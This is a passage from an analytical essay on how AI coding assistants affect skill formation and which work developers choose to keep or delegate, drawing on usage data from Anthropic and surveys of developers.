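One student in the web-page study reasonably asked why they should learn all this if the AI could build it. Most drivers of automatic cars never miss changing gear by hand, and they could spend the time it would have taken to learn on something else. If a skill will almost never be needed, $q$ is close to zero and practising it is a waste. Shen and Tamkin themselves expect that writing code with the syntax from memory will matter less, and they left it out of their quiz.

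Slower learning can be worth accepting even when the skill still has some use. In the two-period example, a programmer who has a 30 per cent chance of needing the skill gains 2 points from replacement and loses 0.9 on average. She may also use the time saved to learn what her customers want or to get better at directing agents. The experiments with programmers tested the skills that AI was replacing, so they would not have measured these other gains.

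The same reasoning applies to the endoscopists. A decline in how many adenomas they find without the software would do patients little harm if hospitals always used it and doctors found more adenomas with it than they ever had alone. The first condition fails whenever the software is unavailable. The second is uncertain, since *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on whether the software helps.

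This reply works best for skills that people don't need for checking the assistant's work. A driver can notice that the car has stopped moving without understanding gears, but a programmer may need to understand a library to notice that an agent has misused it. Shen and Tamkin's AI users were furthest behind at finding errors. Better models will make fewer errors, which lowers $q$, but people may also give them work where each missed error does more damage, which raises $D$. The person who benefits also may not be the one who bears the loss. For example, an employer gets a feature sooner, while a junior developer starts her next job without the knowledge she would have gained by building it herself.

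### Evidence that would settle the question

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why the available data can't show how AI assistants affect users' understanding and skill. Controlled experiments can measure what people learn, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. Records of everyday use cover that scale but show only what people produce.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tries to combine the two by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025 and linking them to the entrants in two international competitions that ban AI and supervise people in person. It treats more first-attempt successes and fewer quick debugging retries as signs of practice with AI. The results are consistent with qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to complement their practice and excluding those who use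 it to replace practice. But programmers who have improved also solve more problems at the first attempt, so these signs can't reliably distinguish AI use from skill.

A better test would randomly assign developers to an assistant that does the work for them or one that supports them in doing it, for several months of ordinary work. Researchers would then ask both groups to complete a new task without AI, extend their own code, and find faults planted in a program written by an agent. To estimate $q$, they would also need to record how often developers actually had to work without AI or find a fault that required understanding the code.

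Finally, the developers who had fallen behind should get a few days of practice and retake the tests. If they caught up, $D$ would be small, and replacement could be worthwhile even for skills that people sometimes need. If they didn't, companies that let agents do their beginners' work could end up with too few people who can check the agents' work.

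## Which work do users keep, and which do they hand over?

Even perfect measures of speed and skill would not show what developers want from their work. One developer may enjoy the tasks that an agent does best, while another would be glad never to do them again. What users do, what they say they want, and what serves their goals can also differ. A programmer may say that she wants to write her own tests but leave them to the agent every Friday afternoon, and she may be better or worse off as a result. The developers in METR's first trial felt faster with AI when they were slower, and the students who built web pages preferred the agent although they knew it left them understanding less. Habits and preferences are therefore evidence of what a user values, but they cannot show what is good for her.

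### Automated and augmented conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports analysing samples of users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic sorts the conversations into five types, and the types into two groups.

| Type | What the user does | Group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Gives Claude a task to complete with little back-and-forth | Automation |
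| Feedback loop | Gives a task, then reacts to the result ("make it more casual") | Automation |
| Task iteration | Works through a task with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on work | Augmentation |

In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) published figures covering most of the previous year for Claude.ai, its website for individual users. The August figures below are calculated from the changes it reported between August and November. A few conversations fitted neither group.

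| Data from | Automation | Augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Most of the change came from directive conversations, whose share rose from 27 to 39 per cent by August, then fell to 32 per cent. Anthropic thinks new features, such as memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude. The augmented share rose slightly again in February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

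Businesses hand over tasks to Claude more often than people who use its website. They often use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests without anyone typing them. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77 per cent of business use through the API as automated, compared with about 50 per cent of use on the website. A company that sorts thousands of invoices through the API has usually decided beforehand that no employee will discuss each one with Claude.

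The two groups don't match the distinction between substitutes and complements, which depends on whether an assistant's action is worth less or more when the user also acts. A request to translate a document counts as automation, but if the user wrote the document, the translation makes her writing useful to more readers. Going through ten versions of a report with Claude counts as augmentation, even if Claude wrote every sentence. The classification describes the form of the conversation. To find out what each party's actions were worth, we would need to know what would have happened without them.

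Changes in the shares can also be misleading, because people move between products. Suppose 45 of 100 conversations on the website are automated, and 20 of those 45 ask for a whole program. If those users switch to Claude Code, 25 of the remaining 80 conversations are automated, so the share drops from 45 to 31 per cent even though nobody has taken back any work. Something like this may be happening, since Anthropic reports that coding is moving from the website to the API, where Claude Code makes up a large share of the traffic.

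The biggest gap in Anthropic's data is the work that people keep for themselves. The samples can show how people work with Claude, but not how much they chose to do without it. If a programmer writes all her own error messages because she likes doing it, that work doesn't appear in the data, and neither does work done with another company's model.

### How much people leave to coding agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

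Whether users seem to keep control depends on whether all decisions are counted equally or weighted by importance. If a session has 10 planning decisions and 40 execution decisions, a typical user makes 7 of the planning decisions and 8 of the execution decisions, or 30 per cent of the total. But a single planning decision, such as what the program is for, can matter more than all 40 execution decisions.

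People who knew more about their task handed over more work with each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. So experts don't keep work just because they could do it themselves. A precise instruction probably lets the agent do more before it needs another one.

Experience with the tool has different effects on Claude's website and in Claude Code. In Anthropic's February sample, people who had signed up for the website at least six months earlier made fewer directive requests and iterated more than newer users. Their conversations were also about 4 percentage points more likely to succeed, after adjusting for the task and other differences. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have left. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run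 for longer without approving each step but also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have switched from routinely approving steps to intervening when something looked wrong.

The product affects how much people hand over. In a later report, based on data from spring 2026, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy in each conversation from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference came from people handing over more of the work on the same kinds of task. The median conversation to write a blog post took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork but one prompt in Claude Code. The users of each product may differ, but probably not this much in how they want to write a blog post.

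Default settings also affect how much work users hand over. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that on several plans the agent no longer asks before most steps by default. It reports that users had been approving 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that approving had become a habit. Even if users had considered every approval carefully, under Horvitz's rule asking would be worthwhile only where an unwanted command does more than about 33 times as much harm as answering a prompt. Deleting a database could still meet that threshold. Longer stretches of unsupervised work are now weaker evidence of what users prefer, because many users will never have chosen the setting.

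### What people say they want

*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) is based on questionnaires that 242 people completed in August and September 2026. Of these, 171 used coding agents at least monthly. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63 per cent of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the survey's percentages don't describe developers in general.

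The questionnaire asked who "should do" each of 19 activities, on a scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". The table shows agent users' answers for some of these activities.

| Activity | Mainly or only the human | Both equally | Mainly or only the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
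| Deciding when and why to reorganise code | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps and risks | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Writing code and checking it with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Carrying out mechanical reorganisation | 8% | 14% | 78% |
| Building throwaway prototypes | 4% | 12% | 84% |

These preferences fit how decisions are divided in Claude Code. Most users want to decide whether code needs reorganising and have the agent do the reorganising. People who didn't use agents agreed about the decisions but wanted to keep more of the execution, and 59 per cent would leave the writing and testing mainly or only to the human. Using an agent may change which work people want to keep, or people who want to write the code themselves may avoid agents.

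Ververs and colleagues also described two ways of working and asked respondents to choose between them for two tasks that were serious but not highly critical. "A clean division of labor" leaves the developer free while the agent works but requires her to judge the result. Solving the task "hand-in-hand" takes continuous attention but leaves her with few misunderstandings and a good grasp of the result. Among agent users, 34 per cent preferred to work hand-in-hand on an easily checked change in code they knew well, compared with 78 per cent for an unfamiliar or subtle task where mistakes wouldn't be obvious.

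The 34 per cent is striking because delegating seems safest for this task. Answers were also polarised, with fewer in the middle of the scale than on either side. But the descriptions combined each way of working with its supposed effects, so someone may have chosen collaboration in order to understand the result well, and might have been happy to delegate if a short explanation were enough for that. The harder task also came with a reminder that the developer would be maintaining the result, which is a reason to understand the code whether or not it is familiar.

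The written explanations suggest that most respondents had practical reasons. Of the 154 people who wrote one, only 14 expressed a purely personal preference, such as enjoying the craft. Many of the others said they would collaborate to understand the code, learn something or keep the work on track. Respondents explained their view just after thinking about work tasks, so engineering reasons may have come to mind more readily than personal ones.

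A larger survey, *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), looked for the reasons behind such limits. It analysed answers from 448 Microsoft developers about where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, which aspects of their work they did not want it to handle, and why. From each answer, the researchers inferred the most autonomy the developer would accept for a task. In 74 per cent of cases, AI could at most produce work that took effect only after the developer approved it. In another 10 per cent, it could go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and in 16 per cent it could work with little or no human involvement.

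Developers were willing to let AI do less in design and planning than in coding, and less still in a group of tasks that included mentoring, learning and communication. For those tasks, developers typically accepted only suggestions from AI. One developer called mentoring "a human thing that shouldn't be handed off to technology".

Choudhuri and colleagues also asked how much developers identified with each task, felt accountable for it and found it demanding. Developers who identified more with a task were less willing to let AI make the decisions in it, and those who found it more demanding were more willing. Both effects were small. A developer with a 26 per cent chance of handing over the decisions would have about a 22 per cent chance if she identified with the task one standard deviation more, and about a 30 per cent chance if she found it one standard deviation more demanding. Developers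 who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all.

All the measured factors together explained about 7 per cent of the variation, and stable differences between individuals explained another 42 per cent. A single setting based on the type of task would therefore suit many developers badly. The survey may also overstate resistance, because it asked what people don't want AI to handle, which assumes that there is something. The analysis excluded 412 people who hadn't written a usable answer, and some of them may have had no objection to AI handling any of their work.

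Programmers are an unusual group, so their answers may not apply to other work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) studied how much control workers across the US workforce want to keep, drawing on 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts. Workers are the better source on what they want to keep, and experts on what AI can do, but neither group can tell from a questionnaire whether handing over a task would turn out well.

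Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. Over half hoped for meaningful work alongside AI or for careers that still mattered, and just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. These wishes are compatible, and at least some people expressed both. The sample excluded infrequent users, and only 12 per cent of respondents were women. The women used Claude in a less automated way than men in similar occupations.

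Pressure from others can also keep people from working the way they want. One developer in Ververs and colleagues' study wanted to do some work alone "without being judged for working slower than with an agent". If that developer gives in and uses the agent, the usage log will look the same as if they had chosen it freely.

### Reasons to keep an action

A user may want to do a task herself because she enjoys it, even if the assistant would do it better. One developer in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey didn't want to hand a design to AI and have it write the code, explaining, "I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems in programming".

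The model of joint performance can include the user's enjoyment of the work, because the reward may depend on who acts as well as on the result. In the earlier table of substitutes, the user and the assistant each score 4 alone and 5 together. If her enjoyment adds 3 points whenever she acts, the scores become 7 for her alone, 4 for the assistant alone and 8 for both. She should then act, even though the assistant is as much of a substitute as before. If she enjoys the work only when she does it alone, the scores are 7, 4 and 5, and the assistant should not act.

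Responsibility for the result is another reason to keep some control over the work. About 90 per cent of the agent users in Ververs and colleagues' survey agreed that developers should be just as accountable for an agent's defective code as for their own. But people disagree about how much control a developer needs to answer for the code. Ververs and colleagues also studied the writings of four early users of coding agents, including Armin Ronacher and Peter Steinberger, who both consider themselves responsible for the outcome. Ronacher reviews every line. Steinberger admits that he doesn't read most of the code, but he keeps track of how the system fits together.

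Accountability matters partly because people who answer for their mistakes have a reason to prevent them. But sometimes the value of an action also depends on who performs it. When a teacher signs a reference for a student, she vouches for someone she knows. An AI might write a better letter, but if the teacher hasn't judged the student herself, her signature misleads the reader. If she has, the assistant can still help her with the wording.

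A user may also keep an action because she doesn't yet know what she wants. Someone writing a wedding speech, for example, may discover what she wants to say only by writing it. If an assistant produces a moving speech from two lines of instructions, she may accept it and never learn what she wanted to say. Her satisfaction would be weak evidence that the assistant had served her goal, because the draft helped form the goal she judged it by. The standard assistance game leaves out this effect because it gives the user a fixed goal from the start.

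Delegating can also help a user work out what she wants, if she sees real alternatives while it is still easy to change course. Someone writing about her sister might read three drafts and realise from the third that she wants to talk about her sister's stubbornness. When Steinberger works on user interfaces, he deliberately gives his agent vague requests, watches the result take shape and then decides what to change. This use of delegation may be why so many developers were willing to leave throwaway prototypes to the agent.

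### Reasons to hand it over

Many tasks are tedious, and that is reason enough for a user to hand them over. One respondent in Ververs and colleagues' survey had been coding for almost 30 years and never wanted to write another line. But delegating can replace one tedious job with another. Another respondent, who saw software as a craft, found that reviewing the agent's code quickly became boring and led to approving whatever was reported to work. An assistant that writes the code but leaves the user to check it may spare the first developer tedious work and make the second one's job worse.

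Delegation also gives people access to work they couldn't do themselves. Someone who can't program loses nothing by delegating it. In Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34 per cent of the time and people in other occupations 29 per cent, by a strict measure that required evidence such as passing tests. By a looser measure that included partial success, the rates were 89 and 88 per cent. A lawyer can now tell an agent which clauses matter and have it write a program that checks a folder of contracts for missing ones.

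Anthropic's data suggest that knowing the subject of a task still matters. Sessions by people who seemed new to the subject met the strict measure of success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When novices ran into trouble, 19 per cent of their sessions ended in failure without any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. The figures therefore support the claim that agents let people work outside their profession, but not the claim that agents let anyone do any task. A model inferred people's occupations, expertise and success from the transcripts, and nobody checked whether people later used the programs.

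Finally, people are entitled to decide how to spend their time. Some developers now refuse to work without AI, and one respondent to Ververs and colleagues described "0% collab 100% divide" as the dream. If a designer makes such a user write part of the code to keep her engaged, the designer overrides her choice about her own work. The designer may have good evidence that she will regret delegating so much, and can tell her so or offer a setting that leaves more of the code for her to write. But she isn't entitled to decide how other people spend their time, and if she submits code she hasn't checked, she hands part of her work to a reviewer who never agreed to do it.
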